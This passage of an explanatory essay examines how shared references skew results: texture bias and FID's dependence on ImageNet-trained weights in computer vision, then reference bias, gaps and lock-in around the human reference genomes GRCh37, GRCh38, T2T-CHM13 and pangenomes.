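|---|---|---|
| Random crops (the usual setting) | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Crops from the centre | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops, with altered colours, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same, but each crop covers at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| The same, with more frequent distortions and training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

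The architecture stayed the same throughout, so texture bias isn't an unavoidable property of CNNs. It came largely from training on random crops, which raised the ImageNet score. Developers who wanted the best published score had good reason to keep random crops, and everyone who downloaded their weights got the texture bias too.

It is less clear whether this preference for texture harms users. Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which they replaced each picture's texture with the style of a random painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave shape answers 81% of the time. Training on both versions and then fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet raised the object detection score on PASCAL VOC from 70.7 to 75.1, which the team attributed to shape. But the network trained only on the painted version scored 70.6, no better than the one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The gain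 may therefore come as much from more varied training pictures as from a preference for shape.

Burgert and colleagues dispute the texture bias altogether. They argue that style transfer strengthens the texture cue by spreading it over the background as well as the object, and that the "texture" often includes pieces of recognisable objects. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have pushed them towards shape. In their own test, they removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy an ordinary ResNet-50 kept. It kept 80% when they smoothed away texture and 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 98% and 76% respectively.

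The two treatments aren't equally strong, so this result is weaker evidence for shape than it looks. By the paper's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates hard edges between the pieces, which may themselves confuse a network. With a coarser three-by-three grid, which breaks up the whole outline but leaves larger pieces intact, ResNet-50 kept 83%. All three teams' results fit a network that depends heavily on small details and much less on the overall outline. Whether to call those details "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition.

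The best cue for a network to rely on also depends on the task. Ritter and colleagues warn against sorting fruit with a network that ignores colour. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

### What the weights encode about people

The activations of ImageNet networks may separate people by age, race or gender, even though the networks produce no scores for these attributes. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, tested three widely used networks for this: VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. They used FairFace, a collection of portraits labeled by seven racial groups, nine age bands and two genders, which makes 126 combinations. Looking at combinations can reveal a bias against, say, older Indian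 women that doesn't show up in the averages for women or for Indian people.

They trained linear classifiers to predict a person's combination of age, race and gender from the activations at various layers. In the middle layers, the classifiers did well on their training portraits and poorly on new ones. The good results are weak evidence, because each classifier had at most about 115 training portraits per combination and tens of thousands of activations to use, enough to memorise the answers. A second analysis compared the groups' average activations. Age made the largest difference in all three networks, especially for infants and people over 70. Racial differences were smaller, and gender differences appeared mainly between the ages of 10 and 59.

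The result for age isn't surprising, since a network that responds to fine detail will probably respond to wrinkles. It means that a later classifier could use information about age if age correlated with the right answer in the new data. It doesn't show that a product built on these weights would treat anybody unfairly.

### Weights as a measuring standard

Researchers who use the weights to take measurements can't fine-tune the biases away, since their results would no longer be comparable with anybody else's. Their best-known measurement is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score for image generators that Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017. The idea is that if generated pictures resemble real ones, an ImageNet network should respond to both collections in much the same way. The calculation goes as follows:

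1. Run the real pictures and a large number of generated ones, often 50,000, through an Inception-v3 network. For each picture, keep the 2,048 activations that come just before the category scores.
2. For each collection, calculate the average of every activation (the list μ) and how the activations vary, alone and together (the covariance matrix Σ).
3. Put these into the formula:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

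The first term is the squared distance between the averages. In the second, Tr means the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If there were only one activation, the second term would be the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose that activation has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for the real pictures, and 0.4 and 0.1 for the generated ones. Each term is then 0.1² = 0.01, and the FID is 0.02. Lower is better. Identical collections score 0, but so do different collections whose averages and covariances match.

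The score depends on one particular weights file. An Inception network retrained from a new seed would have different activations and give different distances. PyTorch users therefore load a converted copy of the original TensorFlow weights, even though torchvision has its own Inception network.

The way pictures are prepared can also change the FID, as Gaurav Parmar, Richard Zhang and Jun-Yan Zhu showed in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021). Inception-v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so a generated portrait 1,024 pixels wide has to be shrunk first. Each new pixel then covers almost 12 old ones, and a good method averages over all of them. Several common software libraries used only the nearest four, which leaves jagged edges and false patterns. Two laboratories using different libraries could therefore report different FIDs for the same pictures. If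 the real training pictures had gone through JPEG compression, compressing the generated ones too could improve the FID, even though compression discards information. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu released a standard implementation to remove these differences.

Even with a standard resizing method, FID still depends on the ImageNet categories. The 2,048 activations are only one linear step away from the category scores, so they mostly describe whatever helps tell the 1,000 categories apart. Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined the consequences in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022). ImageNet has no general category for human faces, so when Inception processes a portrait, its top category may be a bow tie or a seat belt. The FID of a face generator therefore partly reflects whether such things appear as often in its images as in the real portraits.

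They tested this by selecting pictures from an existing generator so that Inception's top categories occurred about as often as in the real collection. The FID fell substantially, although the generator had not changed and the selected pictures were no better. This can also happen by accident. A version of FastGAN whose training relied on an ImageNet network got an FID comparable to that of the established generator StyleGAN2, but people judged its pictures to be worse. ImageNet weights had shaped both the generator and the FID, so the FID was no longer an independent test of the generator.

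Most later metrics use the same idea with a different network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues repeated their comparisons with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, and found its scores much harder to distort in this way. In 2023 George Stein and colleagues compared many metrics with human judgements and recommended activations from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. In 2024 Sadeep Jayasumana and colleagues combined CLIP with a different distance that doesn't assume the activations follow a bell curve. These networks learned from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, which should help with faces. But OpenAI never released the pictures it trained CLIP on, so outsiders can't check them for gaps as Kynkäänniemi's team could with ImageNet's list of categories.

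### One name, several sets of weights

FID users agree on one weights file, but papers that report using "an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50" often don't specify which weights they used. ResNet-50 is an architecture with about 25.6 million weights, and many people have trained it. Torchvision alone offers two sets of ImageNet weights for it. The older set, IMAGENET1K_V1, reaches 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and the newer IMAGENET1K_V2 reaches 80.9%. Torchvision's old option for requesting pretrained weights loads the first set, while the newer "DEFAULT" option loads the second. "DEFAULT" means the best set available, so the same line of code may load different weights after an update.

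The difference goes well beyond accuracy. In their shuffling test, Burgert and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 they had trained in the basic way with one trained using a modern recipe. On intact pictures, the basic network was 95% accurate and the modern one 93%. On pictures shuffled in a six-by-six grid, the basic network kept 28% of its accuracy and the modern one 62%. Part of that gain may come from training on similar pictures, since modern methods often cut up or paste over images in ways that resemble the test. Still, somebody who read that "ResNet-50 depends on local shape" and then downloaded the newer weights would have a rather different network from the one in the claim.

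A higher ImageNet score doesn't guarantee a better starting point. Torchvision's newer recipe includes label smoothing, one of the settings that Kornblith and colleagues found to make frozen features worse for other tasks. A group that plans to freeze the network should probably try both the older and newer weights.

Networks trained with the same recipe can still differ. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 Inception networks that differed only in their seeds and ended with almost the same accuracy. On the psychologists' photographs, the networks matched by shape rather than colour 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. This rate also rose and fell during training, so stopping a run a little earlier could change it. Claims about "ImageNet-trained networks" that rest on one downloaded file per architecture therefore call for caution.

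Old weights also make new architectures look better than they are. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) pointed out that researchers usually trained a new architecture with the latest methods, then compared it with a ResNet-50 result from years earlier. The paper kept the ResNet-50 architecture, updated the training recipe and reached 80.4% without extra data. A new architecture that scored 79% would beat the old 76.1% by almost 3 points, but that gain would come from the training recipe, since the retrained ResNet-50 scores more than 1 point higher.

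"ResNet strikes back" released its weights and training settings in timm, a widely used library of vision models, as a better baseline for later papers. A fair comparison would train both architectures with equal care, which takes more work than copying a number from an old table. Even then, a training recipe may suit one architecture better than another. A group that can't retrain the baseline can at least state the exact weight set, the library version and the file's checksum, so that readers know how old the baseline is.

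## How does a reference genome decide what researchers can see?

Researchers can compare FID scores only if they all use the same Inception weights file. Geneticists share a reference on a much larger scale, with nearly all of them describing a person's DNA by listing its differences from the human reference genome. The Genome Reference Consortium (GRC), which maintains it, released the latest build, GRCh38, in 2013. Standard software can easily place a stretch of someone's DNA that closely resembles the reference, but it may misplace or discard a stretch that the reference lacks or has in a very different version.

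### From short reads to variants

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. The reference is about 3.1 billion letters long, divided into chromosomes, and a person has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. The most widely used sequencing machines can't read a chromosome from end to end. They read pieces of 50 to 300 letters, as Folland, Monahan and colleagues describe in *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* (2026). Software then turns these pieces, called reads, into a list of differences:

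1. The machine reads random pieces until it has covered each position many times, often about 30.
2. For each read, the software searches the reference for the place where it matches best, allowing a few mismatches. This is *alignment*.
3. At each position, the software compares the reads with the reference. If about half of them have a different letter, the person probably carries one copy of each version. If nearly all of them do, both copies differ from the reference.
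4. The software writes down only the differences, or *variants*, each with its chromosome, its position, the reference letter and the person's letter.

The position in step 4 lets laboratories compare results without exchanging their raw data. Even researchers who assemble a genome from scratch usually compare it with the reference afterwards, because this gives different projects a unified coordinate system, as *FixItFelix* explains. The Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD) uses these coordinates to combine data from 807,162 people and report how common each variant is. A doctor who finds a suspicious variant in a child with a rare disease can look it up there. If 3% of people carry the variant, it is very unlikely to cause the disease on its own.

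Laboratories also use ClinVar, a public archive, to record whether they consider a variant harmful. ClinVar had almost 1.6 million entries in December 2022. Gene catalogues likewise store each gene's start and end as positions on the reference. Schneider, Graves-Lindsay and colleagues, who are members of the GRC and helped to make GRCh38, call the reference "the coordinate system on which we annotate our biological knowledge" in *Evaluation of GRCh38 and de novo haploid genome assemblies* (2017).

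### Whose DNA the reference contains

In March 1997 the biologist Pieter de Jong advertised in the *Buffalo News* for volunteers to give blood for the Human Genome Project. One anonymous male donor, known as RP11, supplied about 70% of the reference genome GRCh38. Ten other people supplied 23%, and more than fifty other sources supplied the remaining 7%, according to *Beyond single references* (Nyaga, Zaied and colleagues, 2025).

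The project didn't publish these proportions with the genome. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, another team first formally acknowledged them in 2010, in the 150-page supplement to a paper on Neanderthal DNA. RP11 probably had both African and European ancestors. In a July 2021 preprint, *A complete reference genome improves analysis of human genetic variation*, Aganezov, Yan and colleagues compared his pieces of the reference with genomes from around the world and assigned 56% of the pieces to African ancestry and 28% to European.

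The GRC built the reference mainly by laying cloned pieces of DNA end to end, each roughly 50,000 to 150,000 letters long. Each letter is the one in the donor's piece, whether or not most people have it. Schneider and colleagues call the result a mosaic rather than a consensus. The joins can produce combinations of letters that may not exist in any living person. Aganezov and colleagues looked for pairs of common letters that always occur together in 2,504 people and found 18,813 pairs that GRCh38 combines differently. About 89% of these pairs lie on either side of a join.

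A letter in a reference genome can be a known risk factor for disease. Factor V Leiden is a variant of the *F5* gene that makes blood clots more likely. *Evaluation of Liftover Tools* (Park, Yoon and Park, 2023) reports that the letter listed as the variant has a frequency of 98.1% in GRCh37, the build from 2009, and 1.8% in GRCh38, so GRCh37 has the Leiden letter as its reference and GRCh38 has the usual one. When a laboratory compares patients with GRCh37, the software lists no variant at that position for a patient with two Leiden copies, but it lists one for most healthy people.

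Park and colleagues also show, by mistake, why a position needs a build number. They swap the two positions, giving 169,549,811 for GRCh37 and 169,519,049 for GRCh38. Their own link to gnomAD version 3, which uses GRCh38, contains 169,549,811.

### How reference bias arises

Suppose a person has inherited an A at some position from one parent and a G from the other, and the reference has an A. The machine produces equal numbers of reads from both copies. Every read with the G already has one mismatch, so a sequencing error or another variant nearby is more likely to push it over the software's limit. Say the software places 99% of the A reads and 90% of the G reads. The share of A among the placed reads is then

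0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%

instead of 50%. Now suppose the copy with the G also has 30 extra letters nearby that the reference lacks. Many of its reads include some of those letters, and the software places only 40% of them. The share of A rises to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.40) = 71%.

These placement rates are invented to illustrate *reference bias*, the software's tendency to detect the version in the reference more readily than any other.

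The person's G is still there in both cases, but whether the laboratory misses it depends on how many G reads are left. Because sequencing machines make errors, suppose a program reports a second version only if at least two reads support it. The table gives the chance that the program misses the G, first with 15 reads from each copy and then with only four.

| G reads placed | Share of A among placed reads | G missed, 15 reads per copy | G missed, 4 reads per copy |
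|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | Almost never | 0.4% |
| 40% | 71% | 0.5% | 48% |
| 5% | 95% | 83% | 99% |

Real programs calculate probabilities instead of applying a fixed rule, but the pattern is similar. With plenty of reads, a laboratory can tolerate a fairly strong bias, but extra sequencing helps much less if the software can place almost none of the G reads.

Long differences, called *structural variants* when they span 50 letters or more, are the hardest to find. A read from the middle of a 5,000-letter insertion has no correct place in the reference. Folland and colleagues report that short-read studies have missed over two-thirds of structural variants because GRCh37 and GRCh38 lack the alternative versions. If a database misses a variant in many of its carriers, it underestimates the variant's frequency, and a doctor may then suspect that a harmless variant causes disease because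 it looks rare.

Researchers can measure the bias in a person whose DNA they already know well. *Minimizing Reference Bias with an Impute-First Approach* uses a person known as HG001 and, at positions where HG001 has two versions of the sequence, divides the number of reads with the non-reference version by the number with either version. An unbiased method should give about 50%, and the two cases above would give 48% and 29%. *Measuring, visualizing, and diagnosing reference bias with biastools* introduces the software for this, which can also simulate reads. The user then knows where each simulated read came from and can tell whether the aligner lost it or put it in the wrong place.

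### Gaps, missing copies and false copies

Reference bias would occur even with a flawless reference, and GRCh38 also has gaps and errors. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) count 151 million unknown letters in it. Another 59 million letters are computer-generated stand-ins for highly repetitive regions, including the centromeres, which cells need to divide their chromosomes correctly. Such regions were hard to assemble from cloned pieces of DNA because many repeats are nearly identical, which obscures the order of the pieces.

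Nurk and colleagues, working as the Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) Consortium, used two newer types of sequencing machine. One reads about 20,000 DNA letters at a time with few errors, and the other reads more than 100,000 at a time but less accurately. The team also chose cells from a complete hydatidiform mole, a pregnancy in which the mother's chromosomes had disappeared and the father's had doubled. The two copies of each chromosome were almost identical, so the team didn't have to work out which copy each stretch of DNA came from.

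The result, T2T-CHM13, has 3.055 billion letters and originally covered every chromosome except Y, which the consortium added in 2023. It fills in the missing 8% of the genome with nearly 200 million letters and 1,956 predicted genes, of which 99 probably code for proteins. Much of the new sequence is still too repetitive for short reads. *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, a review, puts the part short reads can reach at just over 19 million letters. Adding the missing sequence also improves results elsewhere in the genome, because reads from those regions no longer match the wrong place.

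Aganezov and colleagues used the same cells to find errors in GRCh38. The two copies of each chromosome in these cells match, so almost no position should appear to have two versions. But when the team aligned real and simulated CHM13 reads to GRCh38, they found 368,574 such positions, many of them clustered in 908 regions. From these they identified 203 places, totaling about 8 million letters, where GRCh38 lacks a copy of a duplicated sequence. Reads from both copies align to the one that is present, so every difference between the copies looks like a variant. The affected genes include *KMT2C*, which doctors examine in connection with an inherited syndrome.

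GRCh38 also contains false duplications. Aganezov and colleagues found 12, affecting 74 genes, that appear neither in T2T-CHM13 nor in any of 268 genomes from around the world. A read from such a gene matches both copies equally well, so the software can't place it with confidence and may miss a real variant. The five largest false copies put DNA from the long arm of chromosome 21 on its short arm. The GRC later concluded that it should not have added those pieces to GRCh38. The same update also removed a false duplication of about 200,000 letters from chromosome 10, so one update can both fix and introduce this kind of error.

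### What changed with a complete reference

Aganezov and colleagues, several of whom helped build T2T-CHM13, tested it on short reads from 3,202 people in the 1000 Genomes Project. They used software as close as possible to that of an earlier analysis with GRCh38. With T2T-CHM13, about 1% more read pairs aligned in a plausible arrangement, and mismatches per read fell by 20% to 25%. The last row of the table comes from 17 people with long-read data.

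| Measure | GRCh38 | T2T-CHM13 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of variants per person | 5.10 million | 4.72 million |
| Variants in a child that don't fit the parents' DNA (median) | 8,879 | 7,484 |
| Structural variants on both copies in all 17 people | 5,147 | 2,260 |

Finding fewer variants is an improvement here, because if every person tested differs from the reference at some position, the reference probably has an error or a very rare version there. In the new and corrected regions, the team found more than 2 million additional variants across the whole group. Results improved in 622 genes of medical interest. In a set of 269 such genes, false variants fell by a factor of up to 12.

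Some of the improvement probably comes from the change of donor. In every non-African group, switching to T2T-CHM13 removed roughly 150,000 variants that all or nearly all members had appeared to carry. In the African group, the number of such variants rose slightly, by 2,364. T2T-CHM13 is mostly of European ancestry, whereas much of GRCh38 comes from a man with substantial African ancestry. A European sample would therefore tend to match T2T-CHM13 better even if both references were complete.

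*T2T-CHM13 improves read mapping and detection of clinically relevant genetic variation* (Schmitz, Ameur and Johansson, 2025), a later study of 1,000 Swedes, also reports fewer mismatches with T2T-CHM13 than with GRCh38 (0.54% of letters, against 0.65%). But the total number of variants rose from 37.9 million with GRCh38 to 47.7 million with T2T-CHM13, while the total for Aganezov and colleagues had fallen slightly, from 59.1 million to 57.3 million. Schmitz and colleagues took their GRCh38 results from an earlier analysis, so different software settings or filters may explain part of the rise.

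There are also signs that many of the extra Swedish variants are errors. Real mutations swap A with G or C with T about twice as often as they make all other swaps combined. Random errors would make these swaps only half as often as the others, because just one of the three possible swaps for each letter is of this kind. The ratio of these swaps to all others fell from 1.80 with GRCh38 to 1.50 with T2T-CHM13, and a rough calculation from the totals puts it near 0.8 for the net increase in variants. Repetitive regions may mutate differently, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the extra variants are errors.

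Schmitz and colleagues checked some of the results against long-read data from three people, looking at new variants that should disable a gene. The long reads confirmed only 11.5% of them in two people and 14.7% in the third. The long-read data had limitations too, but a clinic should be slow to act on such a variant. Short reads still can't distinguish long repeats reliably, even when the reference contains all of them.

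### How much DNA does a single reference leave out?

T2T-CHM13 is the complete sequence of one genome, but people have DNA that it lacks. Estimates of the amount vary widely. In 2018 Rachel Sherman, Steven Salzberg and colleagues aligned 1.19 trillion reads from 910 people of African descent to GRCh38 and assembled the reads that didn't align. They reported about 300 million letters that GRCh38 didn't contain, nearly a tenth of its length. Salzberg told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that he had expected 8 to 40 million.

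That total is for all 910 people combined. Folland and colleagues cite studies that found between 0.16 million and 14.2 million letters of new sequence in a single person. Sherman's team could place only some of the pieces on a chromosome, but they found insertions in 315 genes. Sherman thought a good portion of the new sequence probably belonged to centromeres and chromosome ends. If so, anyone's complete genome would contain much the same kind of sequence, and those pieces would reflect gaps in GRCh38 more than differences between populations.

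Deanna Church, who had helped build the reference, urged caution about the figure. Short reads don't show which of a person's two chromosome copies they came from, so software can join fragments of both copies into a sequence that nobody has and that may not match the reference. Some of the 300 million letters could be highly variable versions of regions that GRCh38 already contains.

Church also described a test from the work on GRCh38, in which her team took sequences they were about to add to the reference, cut them into read-sized pieces and aligned them to GRCh37. About 70% of the pieces matched somewhere, although the sequences they came from were missing from that build. So reads left over after alignment are a poor measure of what is missing, because they can include artefacts and they leave out missing DNA that resembles sequence already in the reference.

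Studies of Chinese genomes differ just as much. Nyaga and colleagues cite one that found 29.5 million new letters of DNA in 275 people and another that found 276 million in 486. Sample size can't easily explain a ninefold difference, so methods probably account for much of it.

Nyaga and colleagues link the single reference genome to unequal medical care. They cite a study in which patients of non-European ancestry had about 23% more variants that doctors could not classify as harmful or harmless. Reference bias may contribute, but genetic databases also contain fewer people of similar ancestry for comparison, which a better reference wouldn't fix by itself.

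### A reference made of many genomes

GRCh38 includes 261 alternative sequences for regions where people differ a lot. Most alignment programs can't use these sequences properly and may treat them as extra copies of the same DNA. According to Nyaga and colleagues, this kind of mishandling caused variation to be wrongly reported in 641 genes in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

A *pangenome* stores many people's genomes as a graph. The graph has a single path where all the genomes agree. Where some have an insertion, the path splits into one branch with the extra letters and one without, then rejoins. Software can match a read to either branch. If the graph contained the 30 extra letters from the earlier example, the share of G reads placed could rise from 40% to nearly that of the A reads.

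*HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026), a July preprint that had not been peer reviewed, presents the second release of the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium. The release contains 460 *haplotypes*, or single sets of chromosomes, from 230 people. The consortium chose most of the new people with an algorithm that repeatedly picked whoever would add the most common variants still missing from the collection.

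Lucas and colleagues tested the result against data from All of Us, an American research programme with about 440,000 sequenced genomes. They listed 7.27 million small variants with a frequency of at least 1% and counted how many occurred in at least one pangenome haplotype. HPRC2 covered 99.43%, compared with 91.92% for the first release. With the cutoff lowered to 0.1%, HPRC2 covered 83% and the first release 62%. They expect 932 haplotypes to cover 99.9% of the common variants, but covering 99% at the lower cutoff would probably take thousands of people.

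The list comes from short reads, so it leaves out variants that short reads can't detect. It also reflects who takes part in an American programme. Lucas and colleagues say that neither All of Us nor the 1000 Genomes Project represents Oceania or East, Central and Southern Africa well. The 99.43% is therefore not an estimate for the world's population.

Coverage is also much worse in some repetitive regions. About a third of the centromere sequences in HPRC2 are broken or contain suspected errors. Even in a pangenome, such faults can hide large differences between people. For example, a stretch of chromosome 8 about 4 million letters long runs backwards in some people. The first release showed this reversal in 17 of its 94 haplotypes, but the consortium found it in 35 after reassembling the same people's genomes with longer reads.

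Users can benefit from the pangenome and keep their old coordinates. Lucas and colleagues aligned reads to the graph but reported the variants as positions in GRCh38. This produced 36% to 52.4% fewer errors in small variants than using GRCh38 alone, depending on the sequencing technology. The benchmark came from a more complete assembly, so it included many difficult regions.

This method still can't report a variant inside DNA that GRCh38 lacks, because the variant has no position there. Lucas and colleagues count a median of 143,275 such variants per person in HPRC2, or 2.6% of each person's total. They propose two schemes for numbering the extra sequence so that ordinary file formats can handle it. In a trial on short reads from nine people, one of the schemes recovered about 33,000 variants per person outside the standard reference. For now, a doctor who finds such a variant can't look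 it up by GRCh38 position in gnomAD or ClinVar.

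## Why do laboratories keep using an old reference genome after a better one exists?

Laboratories keep using an old reference genome because their software, databases and past reports all depend on its coordinates, and the burden of changing them can outweigh the benefit a laboratory expects. The Genome Reference Consortium released GRCh37 in 2009 and GRCh38 in December 2013. *Re-Analysis on GRCh38 with the MANE Select Transcript* (Pennekamp, Praprotnik and colleagues, 2026) still described GRCh37 as widely used and reported two patients whose diagnosis the older genome had delayed.

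The big shared datasets were slow to move too. The 1000 Genomes Project used GRCh37 because that was the build available when its analysis began. *The International Genome Sample Resource (IGSR) collection of open human genomic variation resources* reports that the data's current maintainers realigned the reads to GRCh38 in 2017 and had a new list of variants in late 2018. gnomAD switched to GRCh38 in 2019. Schneider and colleagues report that in 2016 a large American archive received only about 30% as many public alignment files on GRCh38 as on GRCh37. So for about five years after GRCh38 was released, a clinic using it had few large collections on the same build to compare a patient with.

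### What the laboratories said

*Factors Affecting Migration to GRCh38 in Laboratories Performing Clinical Next-Generation Sequencing* (Lansdon, Cadieux-Dion and colleagues, 2021) reports a five-question survey about plans for migrating to GRCh38, sent to 71 laboratories that test patients for inherited conditions. Thirty-three replied, and 28 met the survey's criteria (24 academic and four commercial). Half of the 28 had run fewer than 500 such tests in 2019.

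Only two of the 28 laboratories had moved entirely to GRCh38. Of the 26 still on GRCh37, 15 had no plans to move. Fourteen laboratories said that the benefits didn't outweigh the time and money, and 12 said that they didn't have enough staff. The paper reports these as 50% and 43%. The team's conference poster, *Many Clinical Laboratories Performing Next-Generation Sequencing Have No Future Plans to Migrate* (2021), reports 54% and 46% because it leaves out the two laboratories that had already moved.

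This was a small survey with an unvalidated questionnaire, and fewer than half of the laboratories replied. It is decent evidence that reluctance was common at the time, but it doesn't show how many laboratories use GRCh37 today. The team expected the situation to change within one or two years, because gnomAD, ClinVar and other databases had already moved to the newer reference. That looks too optimistic. In *GREGoR*, a 2024 paper from an American rare-disease research consortium, Dawood, Heavner and colleagues wrote that many clinical laboratories were still using GRCh37.

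### Why the first laboratory to move loses out

Gene catalogues, gnomAD and ClinVar all record positions relative to a particular genome build, and a laboratory's software has to work with all three. *Short-read aligner performance in germline variant identification* notes that the available annotations may determine which reference a laboratory has to use, however well the software performs. Dawood and colleagues attribute part of the delay in switching to the wait for allele frequencies, software and clinical databases on GRCh38. Meanwhile, researchers kept discovering disease genes with GRCh37, which made the old build even more useful.

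A rough model shows why this can hold everybody back. Let g be the value of the better sequence to one laboratory, v the value of the outside resources it relies on, p the share of those resources that already use the new build, and c the laboratory's own cost of switching. If each resource works with only one build, moving pays when

g + pv > (1 − p)v + c.

At the start p is 0, so a laboratory gains by switching only if the better sequence is worth more than all the outside resources and the cost of switching combined. Once everything has moved, p is 1 and the laboratory gains if g + v is greater than c. Real databases often support both builds for a while, which softens the effect. But there is still *lock-in*, meaning that each laboratory does better by waiting for the others, even if all of them would be better off on the new build.

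By the time of the survey, gnomAD had moved and p was no longer close to 0. The laboratories mostly cited c, their own cost, which is considerable. *Laboratory considerations for GRCh37 to GRCh38 reference genome transition* (Aggarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2025) is a bulletin from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. It explains that GRCh38 arrived at about the time clinical sequencing became widely available. Many laboratories had already built and validated their software on GRCh37, and they were unlikely to have a procedure for validating a change of reference. Faults after a switch may be systematic or may appear only in rare cases, so the bulletin suggests that laboratories consider every variant in the unfiltered data, rather than only the clinically relevant ones they would normally check.

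Curtin (2021) reports in *Human Reference Genome Choice Impacts Variant Calling, But Switching is Tricky* that clinical laboratories must also realign their existing data so that their internal database matches the new build. If a laboratory tested a girl on GRCh37 in 2014 and tests her brother on the new build this year, somebody has to make sure that the two reports refer to the same variant. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that laboratories may have to support both builds "potentially indefinitely". The archive grows every year, so c will probably be higher for a laboratory that waits.

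Valerie Schneider, who led one of the GRC's teams, gave much the same explanation in *Behind the Curve* (2016). She expected laboratories to resist moving as long as they thought it cost more than using outdated data. I think the comparison is also lopsided in practice, because laboratories can see the cost of moving in a budget but can't see the variants they miss by keeping the old build.

### Converting the coordinates

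A laboratory can try to avoid this work by translating its old positions into new ones, which geneticists call *liftover*. The software uses an alignment that divides the two builds into matching blocks to calculate how far each block has shifted. For example, it converts the factor V Leiden position on chromosome 1 from 169,519,049 in GRCh37 to 169,549,811 in GRCh38 by adding 30,762, and it adds the same number to any other position in that block.

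The position is now right, but the patient's record may still be wrong. GRCh37 has the Leiden letter as its reference, so a patient with two Leiden copies matches the reference and has no variant recorded at that position. Liftover therefore has nothing to convert there, and the converted record omits the Leiden variant even though the patient carries it.

Other changes between the builds cause different problems. The sizes in this table come from Schneider and colleagues.

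| Change from GRCh37 to GRCh38 | Size | Effect on liftover |
|---|---|---|
| Old sequence without a match in the new build | 5 million letters | Variants there have nowhere to go |
| New sequence without a match in the old build | 75 million letters | Stays empty, because nobody could record variants there |
| Sequence that now runs the other way | 11 million letters | The software must reverse the order and swap each letter for its partner |
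| Corrections to individual positions | 8,248 positions | The reference letter may change |
| Extra copies of a sequence | Affects 210 of 113,368 ClinVar variants | A variant has more than one possible position |

Schneider also noted in 2016 that different conversion tools can disagree about the same data.

Even a perfect conversion would only move the old conclusions to the new build, without repeating the alignment that led to them. Schneider and colleagues aligned one woman's reads to both builds. Among read pairs that had a unique but imperfect match in GRCh37, in regions identical in both builds, 4.19% aligned somewhere else in GRCh38. The new build contained a better match for some of them, so a laboratory may get different results even for a gene that the GRC didn't change.

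For many patients, the difference between the builds will be small. *Clinical Validation of Genome Reference Consortium Human Build 38 in a Laboratory*, by Lansdon, Cadieux-Dion and Herriges, describes how their own laboratory validated the move and reports only "a small number of clinically significant changes."

### Two patients with a missing exon

Pennekamp and colleagues describe two patients for whom the difference mattered. Both had primary ciliary dyskinesia, in which the tiny hairs that clear mucus from the airways don't move properly. One cause is damage to both copies of the gene *ODAD4*. The protein-coding part of this gene is split into 12 stretches called *exons*. GRCh37 is missing exon 9, which falls into a gap.

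The first patient was a 19-year-old man with chronic sinus disease, ear infections and mirror-reversed organs. A gene panel, which sequences only selected exons, included *ODAD4* but found no cause. The laboratory had designed and analysed the panel with GRCh37. A second team then sequenced the whole genomes of the man and his parents and aligned the reads to GRCh38. Both of his copies of *ODAD4* lacked the same DNA base in exon 9, which cuts the protein short.

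The second patient was a nine-year-old girl. Her panel detected one damaging variant, in exon 1, inherited from her mother, but one damaged copy doesn't cause the disease. The researchers then compared both builds with the gene's MANE Select *transcript*, the agreed list of exons that laboratories should use. They noticed that GRCh37 lacked exon 9, sequenced that exon separately and found a damaging variant inherited from her father. Under the microscope, all 50 cross-sections of her cilia lacked the motor structures that depend on this gene.

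Pennekamp and colleagues credit both the new build and the current transcript. Analysis on GRCh37 could not have found a variant in exon 9 in either patient, whichever transcript was used, because that build lacks the exon. The current transcript helped the researchers find the girl's variant by showing them where to look. It played no comparable part in finding the man's variant, though the team used it to describe and assess the result.

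The paper's claim that the assay was not to blame is harder to accept, because the man was diagnosed after two changes, from GRCh37 to GRCh38 and from a panel to whole-genome sequencing. Nobody aligned his whole-genome reads to GRCh37 for comparison, although the gap in that build would almost certainly have hidden the variant. Realigning his old panel data to GRCh38 would probably not have helped either, because the panel wasn't designed to capture exon 9. Both patients needed new sequencing. A laboratory that moves to GRCh38 by rerunning its software on stored panel data could therefore miss cases like these, and liftover would miss them too.

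Two patients are too few to show how often this happens, but their cases support the paper's advice to look again whenever a patient has strong signs of a recessive disease and the test finds only one damaged copy of the gene, or none.

### How many genes depend on the build?

For a wider estimate, Pennekamp and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,572 *exomes*, the protein-coding parts of people's genomes. About 1.5% of single-letter variants and 2.0% of short insertions and deletions differed between GRCh37 and GRCh38. Dawood and colleagues report that 206 genes, including eight known disease genes, had an unusually high share of these differences.

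The choice of reference has a larger effect on measurements of gene activity, which laboratories make by sequencing RNA. Dawood and colleagues cite 1,492 genes whose measured activity depends on the reference, and 3,377 that appear active with one reference but not with another. Together, these differences affect 512 known disease genes. A different activity reading doesn't necessarily change a diagnosis, so these are best treated as genes to be careful with.

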